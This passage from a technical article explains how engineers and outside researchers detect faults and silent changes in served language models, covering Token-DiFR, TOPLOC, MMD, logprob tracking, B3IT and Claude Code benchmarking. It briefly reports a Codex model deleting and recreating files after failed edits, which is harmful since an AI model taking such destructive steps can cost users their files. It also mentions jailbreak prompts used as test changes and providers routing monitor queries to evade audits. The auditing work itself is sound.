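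A new feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. With users' help, they sorted through more than 100 reports a day. They also trained statistical models on hourly data to see whether hardware, software version, time of day or subscription plan predicted which users kept using Codex.

OpenAI found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Besides the slightly weaker old hardware and the bug that switched languages, it found several smaller problems:

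- A growing share of sessions used compaction, and results got worse with each compaction in a session. Part of the trouble was that the software was summarizing earlier summaries.
- When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again. An interruption between the two steps could leave the user without the file.
- The model sometimes retried a slow task with longer and longer time limits, which made Codex seem slow even though average response times had improved.

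OpenAI tested two months of prompt changes and found no contribution to the decline. It also compared the raw tokens that reached the model under several versions of the API software, going back months. This revealed two extra newline characters around the description of the tools, which OpenAI concluded did no harm.

The investigation shows that complaints can grow without one big cause, but it didn't find everything. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, describes a fault that OpenAI shipped on October 1 and that remained after the investigation. A security step in the released program changed the environment variables (settings that programs inherit from the user's shell) for commands that Codex launched. Some commands then fell back to different behaviour without an error message.

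According to Fitch, the fault appeared only in release builds and only when certain environment variables were set. He reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and says it was fixed the next day. OpenAI had evaluated every version of the program since 0.40, including 0.43.0, the first faulty one, but a test machine without those variables would not have shown the fault. This is Fitch's own account, though he links to the bug report and the release notes.

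### Tracing a fault by swapping one part

To find a cause, an engineer replaces one part of the served system, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether the fault appears or disappears. The parts are the weights and the three steps in answer = Sample(Run(weights, Assemble(message))), plus the product code that handles the result.

| Part | What the engineer does | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
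| Weights | Compares hashes of the files on good and bad servers | Retraining, quantization or the wrong model |
| Assemble | Runs the old and new context on one healthy server | The prompt, the harness or a search step |
| Run | Sends one context to two groups of servers and compares the logits | Kernels, precision or hardware |
| Sample | Gives two samplers the same logits, settings and random seed | Token selection |
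| Product code | Gives the old and new code the same output tokens | Parsing, retries or time limits |

Comparing hashes is a good place to start because it takes minutes and needs no statistics. Comparing the exact input tokens takes only a little more effort, as OpenAI's discovery of two newlines shows. Benchmarks take much more, so it makes sense to run them only on components that differ.

To swap the Assemble step, engineers need a record of the context that the model received. Companies that keep few logs to protect privacy will often lack one, so reports that users submit voluntarily are especially valuable. Engineers also have to replay the context under the conditions that produced the fault, because a bug that depends on batch size may disappear when they send the same request alone to an idle server.

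If a changed prompt caused the regression, the engineer can test its lines by removing them one at a time, as xAI and Anthropic did. When 20 harmless lines are each tested at a 5% significance level, on average one will seem to matter by chance, so the engineer should repeat any positive result on new tasks. Checking for combined effects takes many more trials. Twenty lines form 190 pairs, which would require more than 700,000 trials at 3,760 per pair.

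When many changes went out together, an engineer can find the cause faster by reverting half of them, checking whether the fault is gone, and repeating the test on the half that contains the cause. Six rounds are enough for 64 changes if exactly one is responsible. But in August 2025, Claude had three overlapping bugs, so reverting the cause of any one would have left complaints about the other two.

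### Token-DiFR: replaying the choice of every token

Benchmarks measure whether an answer is good, while inference verification checks only whether a server computed the answer correctly from a given context. Verification needs far less data because each token provides evidence.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference). It relies on the fact that anyone who knows the seed, the number that starts the random generator, can predict the random sampling. Many serving engines, including vLLM, sample by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

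The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the original context and the finished answer. It recreates the random numbers from the seed and checks whether the server's token wins at each position. If the server claims token c, the score is:

d = max_i (z_i + T g_i) − (z_c + T g_c)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and g_i is the random number. The score is zero when the verifier would have picked the same token. The next table uses the earlier customer-support agent example, at temperature 1, with invented random numbers.

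| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.50 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 1.30 | 2.65 |
| ask_clarify | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| deny_request | −1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

With this seed, a healthy server should choose escalate_case. If it chose lookup_order, the score would be only 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it chose deny_request, the score would be 2.75, which is suspicious. That token has a 1.9% chance under ordinary sampling, so a verifier who didn't know the seed would have to attribute the choice to chance.

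The check takes less computing time than generating the original answer, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together instead of producing them one after another. Its throughput is often three to five times higher.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between healthy setups. The table gives results for the hardest of the three, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the faulty system scores higher than one from a healthy system, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

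| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.9776 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 0.8317 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

One long answer is enough to detect 4-bit weights, but 10,000 tokens are not always enough to detect a slightly wrong temperature. That comparison included healthy servers with different GPUs, which widened the range of normal variation. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

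The researchers also simulated a bug much like the one that hit Claude. The sampler ignored the logits at 1% of steps and picked at random from the most likely tokens. When it picked from the top two, the average score for the Qwen model couldn't distinguish the bug from normal variation. The researchers then kept only the most extreme scores, which make up about one in 10,000 on healthy servers, and 10,000 tokens were enough to separate the two perfectly. Like the scan for foreign characters, this method worked because it looked for rare events, which the average had hidden.

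Token-DiFR would probably have detected Claude's lost-token bug, provided that the trusted copy didn't use the same faulty top-k operation. When the sampler lost a token that scored far above the others, the verifier would have found a large gap between that token's score and the score of the token the server chose.

The routing bug would have been harder to detect. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a random sample of 500 answers should include about four misrouted ones and has a 98% chance of including at least one. But if the check wrongly flags 1% of healthy answers, it will also raise about five false alarms. Engineers would need a stricter threshold, or they could group the scores by server and look for outliers.

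### What a passing replay rules out

The verifier takes the context as given, so it can't detect a wrong prompt by itself, but it can help trace one. If someone replays Grok's July answers with the old instructions included, a correct server will pass, because the model was likely to produce those answers from that text. That result rules out Run and Sample and leaves Assemble as the suspected source of the fault. A replay with the prompt that xAI meant to use should show large differences.

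In a small audit in November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Their servers may have been computing correctly from a slightly different input.

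The result also depends on which systems serve as the reference. When the researchers ran the Qwen model correctly in another program, from Hugging Face, its answers diverged about as much as those from an 8-bit cache. They left that program out of their main baseline for healthy systems. A provider also has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and it can't get that limit from a score alone.

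Token-DiFR also requires the weights, the sampling code and, above temperature 0, the seed, so Anthropic could use it on Claude but its customers could not. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, though the paper doesn't report that the company uses the method. The researchers had not tested it with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them.

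### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's activations instead of the chosen tokens. The server records the 128 largest values in the last layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding errors tend to disturb small values most, so the largest ones stay nearly the same on different hardware.

The server encodes these values and their positions in the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the whole last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A verifier reruns the model on the same text and compares the results. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size) don't match, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

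Across different GPUs and attention kernels, healthy runs had at most 28 mismatches. The researchers then added system prompts to the server's input but not to the verifier's. Even the mildest prompt, a short instruction to praise tacos, caused at least 67 mismatches. Using a different model caused at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests.

But the tests used fairly large changes. Ong and colleagues warn that small prompt edits and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect, and that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation is narrow. Karvonen and colleagues built a similar fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which compresses the activations differently and needs 25–75% less data for the same accuracy. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens.

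Neither fingerprint can check the sampler. A server could pick tokens by any method, run the correct model over the result and submit valid activations. Neither fingerprint would have caught the Claude bug that lost the most likely token. To cover both Run and Sample, a provider needs either a fingerprint and a token check, or Token-DiFR with enough tokens.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check answers that were generated for training a model on computers the organizers did not control. Verifiers checked the answers up to 100 times faster than those computers could produce them. They could also check only random samples, since a contributor who doesn't know which answers will be tested has a reason to compute them all honestly.

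### Did the promised changes work?

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live systems, and better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. In April 2026, it said it had immediately been able to confirm that its API and inference layer were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had taken weeks to find the faults there. The new checks may have helped, but in 2026 there was apparently no fault in that layer to find, and no outsider verified the result.

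The second postmortem therefore promised changes to how the company develops the product:

- More employees would use the exact public build of Claude Code.
- Every change to its system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with further tests of single lines.
- Instructions written for one model would go only to that model.
- Changes that might reduce intelligence would get a longer trial period and a gradual release.
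- Anthropic's automated code reviewer would be able to read related code in other repositories.

Anthropic had some evidence for the last change. When it gave Opus 4.7 the original code containing the clearing bug, along with the related repositories, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. But this was a single bug that the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

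In October 2026, Anthropic described its review process in a post that the Japanese technology site @IT summarized in *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. A change to the system prompt or to caching now needs approval from one person. New features normally go to employees first and then to the public in stages, and engineers can switch them off without a new release. Between June and September, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%.

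These figures are encouraging but inconclusive. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts, which is what users experience, would have risen by 20%. Changes are also reverted only after someone notices a problem, so a change that introduced a fault like the clearing bug would count as a success until someone discovered the fault.

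The volume of code is another concern. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of the codebase. The clearing bug arose where context management, the API and extended thinking interact, and a reviewer who knows only one of them is most likely to miss a fault there.

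Automated tests can cover some of these gaps. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends end-to-end tests, property tests and differential tests. A differential test gives two versions of a program the same input and compares the results. A property test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. For the clearing code, a property test could create sessions with breaks at random points and check that the model's context still contains all the reasoning written since the last break. Such a test would have caught the bug if it included at least three messages after a break.

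## How can outsiders detect that a served model has changed?

Outsiders can usually only send requests and read the answers, while a provider can compare weight files and replay requests on a trusted copy of its model. An unchanged model often answers the same request in different ways, so one odd reply proves little. Outsiders therefore have to compare many answers from before and after a suspected change.

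### Two samples of answers

Suppose someone sends a fixed set of prompts to a service in January and again in March. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the January system gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the March system. A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the set and every answer y

Outsiders can't see these probabilities, so they work with samples. They calculate a distance between the January answers and the March answers, then estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large. One way is a permutation test, which mixes all the answers together, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, and measures the distance between the groups each time. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is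 0.8%, which is good evidence of a change.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a reference sample of outputs with a sample from the served model. For an open-weight model, the tester can generate the reference sample by running the published weights. For a closed model such as Claude, the only reference is the service's own earlier output, so someone must have collected it before the change.

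Earlier work relied on benchmarks. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this takes thousands of queries, and that the versions were known to be different, so the comparison did not test for silent changes. A later project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

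A benchmark score can also drop because a model's behaviour has changed, even if its ability has not declined. If a coding benchmark runs each reply as a program, a new version that puts a sentence of explanation before its code will fail every task, even if the code is as good as before. A two-sample test would also detect this change, but it would show only that the answers differ, so the tester would still have to find out whether they are worse.

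### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test compares the text of the answers position by position. Let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The distance between the samples, called the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is:

MMD = (average k within sample 1) + (average k within sample 2) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

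Suppose two January answers match at 30 of 50 positions on average, and so do two March answers, but a January answer matches a March answer at only 28. Before any rescaling, the MMD is 30 + 30 − 2 × 28 = 4. If nothing had changed, January and March answers would also match at about 30 positions on average, and the MMD would be close to zero.

The researchers tried the test on five open-weight models that they had quantized or watermarked. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text.) With 25 prompts, 10 answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real change, of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit computation. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

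In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one model, covering nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that alter a model's output. One of them, Together, passed every test. Liang, a co-author of the paper, is a co-founder of Together, a connection the paper discloses.

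The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. They also varied less. Asked to continue a text about a book of interviews, Perplexity's version gave the same publisher and year in all three published examples, while Meta's weights produced varied continuations. A lower temperature could reduce variation in this way without any change to the weights.

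The distance between two systems is only a rough guide to how much they differ in quality. On a coding benchmark, it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between pairs of systems (R² = 0.392). Two systems can both score below 10% and still be far apart if one writes faulty programs and the other writes nonsense.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It found that one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers distinguishable from the official models' answers. But the paper warns that finding no difference does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the samples the researchers evaluated.

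### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A tester who has the weights can generate reference answers without paying the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask the service each question once and their own copy of the model 100 times. They then measure how unlikely each answer's tokens are by averaging the logarithms of their ranks, where the most probable next token has rank 1, the second most probable has rank 2, and so on.

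If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 reference answers, its percentile is 0.73. When the service runs the same system as the tester, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If they bunch up, the two systems differ. For instance, they bunch near 1 when the service keeps producing tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. The researchers measure the unevenness with the standard Cramér–von Mises test.

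They also considered services that apply a change to only some requests. Each figure below is the test's average power as that share rises from 0 to 100%, with 100 prompts per test.

| Hidden change | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking system prompt (three versions) | 0.858–0.893 | 0.892–0.895 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.392 | 0.586 |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The test allows a 5% false alarm rate, so a method that couldn't detect any change would still score 0.05. The test did no better than that on the 8-bit versions of these two models, and only slightly better, at 0.132, on an 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B.

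The results for hidden prompts are relevant to Grok because they show that outsiders can detect a changed instruction from a model's answers alone. But the researchers used jailbreaking prompts, which have a strong effect because they aim to override a model's safety training. A milder instruction, such as Claude Code's length limit, could be much harder to detect.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a harmless difference could trigger the MMD test. On one hosting service, it flagged Mistral in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in only 19%. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged Mistral in 21% of trials.

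The rank test needs a local copy of the model, so an outsider can't use it on Claude, ChatGPT or Grok unless the provider has published the weights of that version.

### Tracking the logprobs of one token

Logprobs contain more information than text. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 58%, a tester would need thousands of sampled answers to notice, but the logprob shows the change directly. However, logprobs also fluctuate when the served model has not changed.

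Chauvin and colleagues deal with this by averaging. Their method, logprob tracking, sends the letter "x" repeatedly and records the logprobs for the first token of the reply. For each token i, let a_i be its average logprob in the first sample and b_i its average in the second. With n different tokens, the distance is:

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

If three tokens have average logprobs of −0.50, −1.40 and −2.10 in the first sample and −0.56, −1.31 and −2.13 in the second, S is (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.06. A permutation test determines whether 0.06 is unusual for this endpoint. APIs return only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. When it is, the method uses the lowest logprob in that reply, since the token's true value can't be higher.

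To compare methods, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. The next table gives the results for five small models. As in the Token-DiFR results, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
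| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so logprob tracking may not be more accurate, but it is clearly cheaper. The costs assume one round of queries an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. For logprob tracking, a round is one request with one or two input tokens and one output token. Each request costs about $0.000016, so a year of hourly requests (8,760) costs about 14 cents.

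Every change in TinyChange alters the weights, so none of these scores measures how well a method would detect a new system prompt, a broken kernel or a faulty sampler. Logprob tracking would very likely detect a new system prompt in the API, because the probability of the first token depends on everything before it. But it could miss other changes, such as one Chauvin and colleagues mention, where a provider shortens answers at busy times by making the end token more likely. That would leave the first token as it was.

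Logprob checks could also miss a sampling fault. If the server calculates the logprobs before a faulty sampler drops the most probable token, the logprobs will look normal while the text gets worse. The likelihood of this depends on when the provider's software records the logprobs.

Many services don't return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request returned them. Access can also change without notice. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token queries there but not on OpenAI's own API.

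### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the model's text output. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

Take a prompt with two possible next tokens, A and B, whose logits differ by δ. At temperature T, the probability of A is:

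p = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ / T))

Suppose a small change to the model raises A's logit by 0.02. The next table compares a prompt where A and B were tied with one where A was already ahead by 1.

| Temperature | Tied prompt: probability of A | A ahead by 1: probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 73.1% → 73.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55.0% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

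At temperature 1, random sampling hides such a small shift, so neither prompt is much use for detecting it. At very low temperature, the prompt whose most likely answers are tied becomes extremely sensitive to the shift, while the other prompt gives the same answer before and after the change.

The paper proves this in general terms with a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well the best possible test can detect small changes. For two tokens, the square of the ratio is proportional to p(1 − p) / T², where p is the probability of one token and T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, p is one half, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero.

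Rounding can produce exact ties between tokens, and ordinary fluctuations can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. To find inputs that produce such ties or near-ties, called border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

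The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. For later checks, three answers to each are enough. If A and B are equally likely, all three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time. If the inputs behave independently, this happens on all five only about once in a thousand checks. But a small change to the model usually makes one answer more likely than the other, so that each input gets the same answer every time.

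On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative was Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, which reached 0.88 for $67. B3IT detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

These are again weight changes. Because B3IT uses the chosen token, it can in principle detect sampling faults that logprobs would miss. But border inputs are a poor choice for detecting the fault that dropped Claude's most likely token. If A and B alternate as the most likely token and the sampler drops whichever is ahead, users still get A about half the time and B the other half. A prompt with one obvious answer would detect this fault better, because at temperature 0 the answer should never change.

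### How often do services change silently?

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid versions, so there may have been slightly fewer separate events.

They counted a shift only if S exceeded 1.0, which means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but such a change would normally be too small to count here.

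Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. If all the endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, the rate was about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year for closed models and about 1.1 for open-weight ones. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no changes. A developer who chooses an open-weight model for its stability therefore still needs to check the hosting company.

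In June and July 2025, the researchers asked four providers about changes they had suspected earlier. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without the providers' records, nobody can tell how many of the 37 suspected changes were upgrades, faults or false alarms.

At least one change was probably harmless. On an endpoint run by the company Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

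In a smaller field test of B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was at Together, whose public changelog confirms that the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model, on January 29, 2026. Two other changes affected DeepSeek V3 at other hosts. They may be related to a similar swap that Together had announced a few days earlier, but this is a guess.

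Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so the higher rate doesn't show that silent changes have become more common. The one confirmed change was to the weights, so it adds no evidence that B3IT can find faults in prompts or serving software.

### Faults that an hourly check can miss

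A monitor can detect a fault only if the fault affects its own requests. Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests at first. At that rate, a monitor sending one query an hour would have about an 18% chance of hitting the bug in a day, if the queries were independent. At 16%, the chance would be about 98%, but the bug reached that rate only in the worst hour, when the monitor would have sent a single query. Because Anthropic's routing was sticky, the queries would not have been fully independent, and a monitor could have missed the bug for weeks.

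Logprob tracking can miss a fault even when a request hits it, because the method averages over 24 replies. If only one reply is faulty, its logprobs would have to differ from the normal ones by an average of 24 to raise S to 1.0, which means probabilities changing by a factor of more than 20 billion. With four faulty replies, an average difference of 6 is enough. The method is therefore much more sensitive to small changes that affect every request than to large changes that affect only a few. To find a rare fault, a tester would do better to look for individual outliers, as the providers' token checks can.

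Short faults can also go undetected. B3IT's field study counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so it would have discarded the 56.5-hour fault in Claude Opus 4.1 that Willison reported. A daily check could have missed the night when ChatGPT produced nonsense. Shorter limits would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms.

A dishonest provider could also recognize the monitor's requests and route them to the original model. A customer who sends the letter "x" every hour, for example, is easy to identify. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by taking their prompts from real conversations.

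None of these tests identifies a cause, because new weights, a different chat template or a change of GPU could all produce the same result. Outsiders can sometimes narrow down the cause. If an open-weight model changes at one host but not at four others, the cause probably lies with that host. If a developer supplies the full system prompt and the answers still change, the developer can rule out a change to that prompt, though the provider may add text of its own.

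The largest gap in API monitoring is that it can't detect faults in a product's own prompt, settings or conversation history, such as those in Claude Code in 2026 or @grok in July 2025.

### Testing the product itself

Outsiders have to use the product as customers do to detect faults of this kind. MarginLab runs Claude Code every day on 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's description of itself as an independent third party and says that Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem prompted the project.

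The tracker runs the latest model in the latest release of Claude Code, without a harness of its own, so its results reflect Anthropic's system prompt, default settings and context management. But the weights and the harness can both change between daily tests, so readers can't tell from a lower score alone which was responsible.

With only 50 tasks a day, the pass rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points for a daily result to be statistically significant, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. The threshold is 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 for 1,400 tasks. The last two figures look slightly too low, because the threshold should shrink with the square root of the sample size, which gives 5.2 and 2.6. Larger daily samples would be expensive. The tracker's developer estimated that 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, and used a $200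 monthly subscription instead.

In early 2026, qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. A co-author of the original SWE-bench replied that much of the change could be noise, and recommended testing on 300 tasks, five or ten times a day.

The drop is larger than MarginLab's monthly threshold of 2.6 points, but it may not be much larger. If the baseline comes from a similar number of trials, its own random error raises the threshold to about 3.7 points. A site that also tests for a drop every day will raise false alarms. At a 5% significance level, 30 independent daily tests have a 79% chance of producing at least one.

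A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team confirmed in the same discussion that a problem in the harness had begun on January 26, and that the company had rolled it back on January 28. This supports testing the whole product, since an API monitor would probably have missed a harness fault. But the fault can't explain a month of lower scores, because the pass rate would have had to fall by 40 points on three of 30 days to lower the monthly average by 4 points. The team member didn't say how much the fault had affected results, so the reply doesn't confirm the decline that the tracker had reported.

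The faults of March and April 2026 would also have been hard for such a tracker to detect. The length limit caused a 3% drop and was live for about five days, long enough for 250 trials, for which the threshold is about 6 points. A tracker that always uses the newest model would also have switched to Opus 4.7 on the day the limit was introduced. A benchmark that starts a new session for each task would never have triggered the bug that cleared old reasoning after a break.

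Session logs from real work do include such breaks, and they cost nothing extra to collect. Rentier Digital argues that figures from logs, like those in Laurenzo's audit, are more than an impression because they record what the agent did. However, the logged tasks change from week to week.

A more controlled method is to give the same tasks to an old release and a new release of Claude Code on the same day, with the same model. The harness runs on the user's computer, so a tester can keep an old copy, though Anthropic may still change some features remotely. If only the new release does worse, the harness is the likely cause. Detecting a 3-point drop, as in the previous section's example, takes about 780 tasks when both versions attempt the same ones. MarginLab estimates $2 to $3 per task, so running both releases would cost roughly $3,100 to $4,700.
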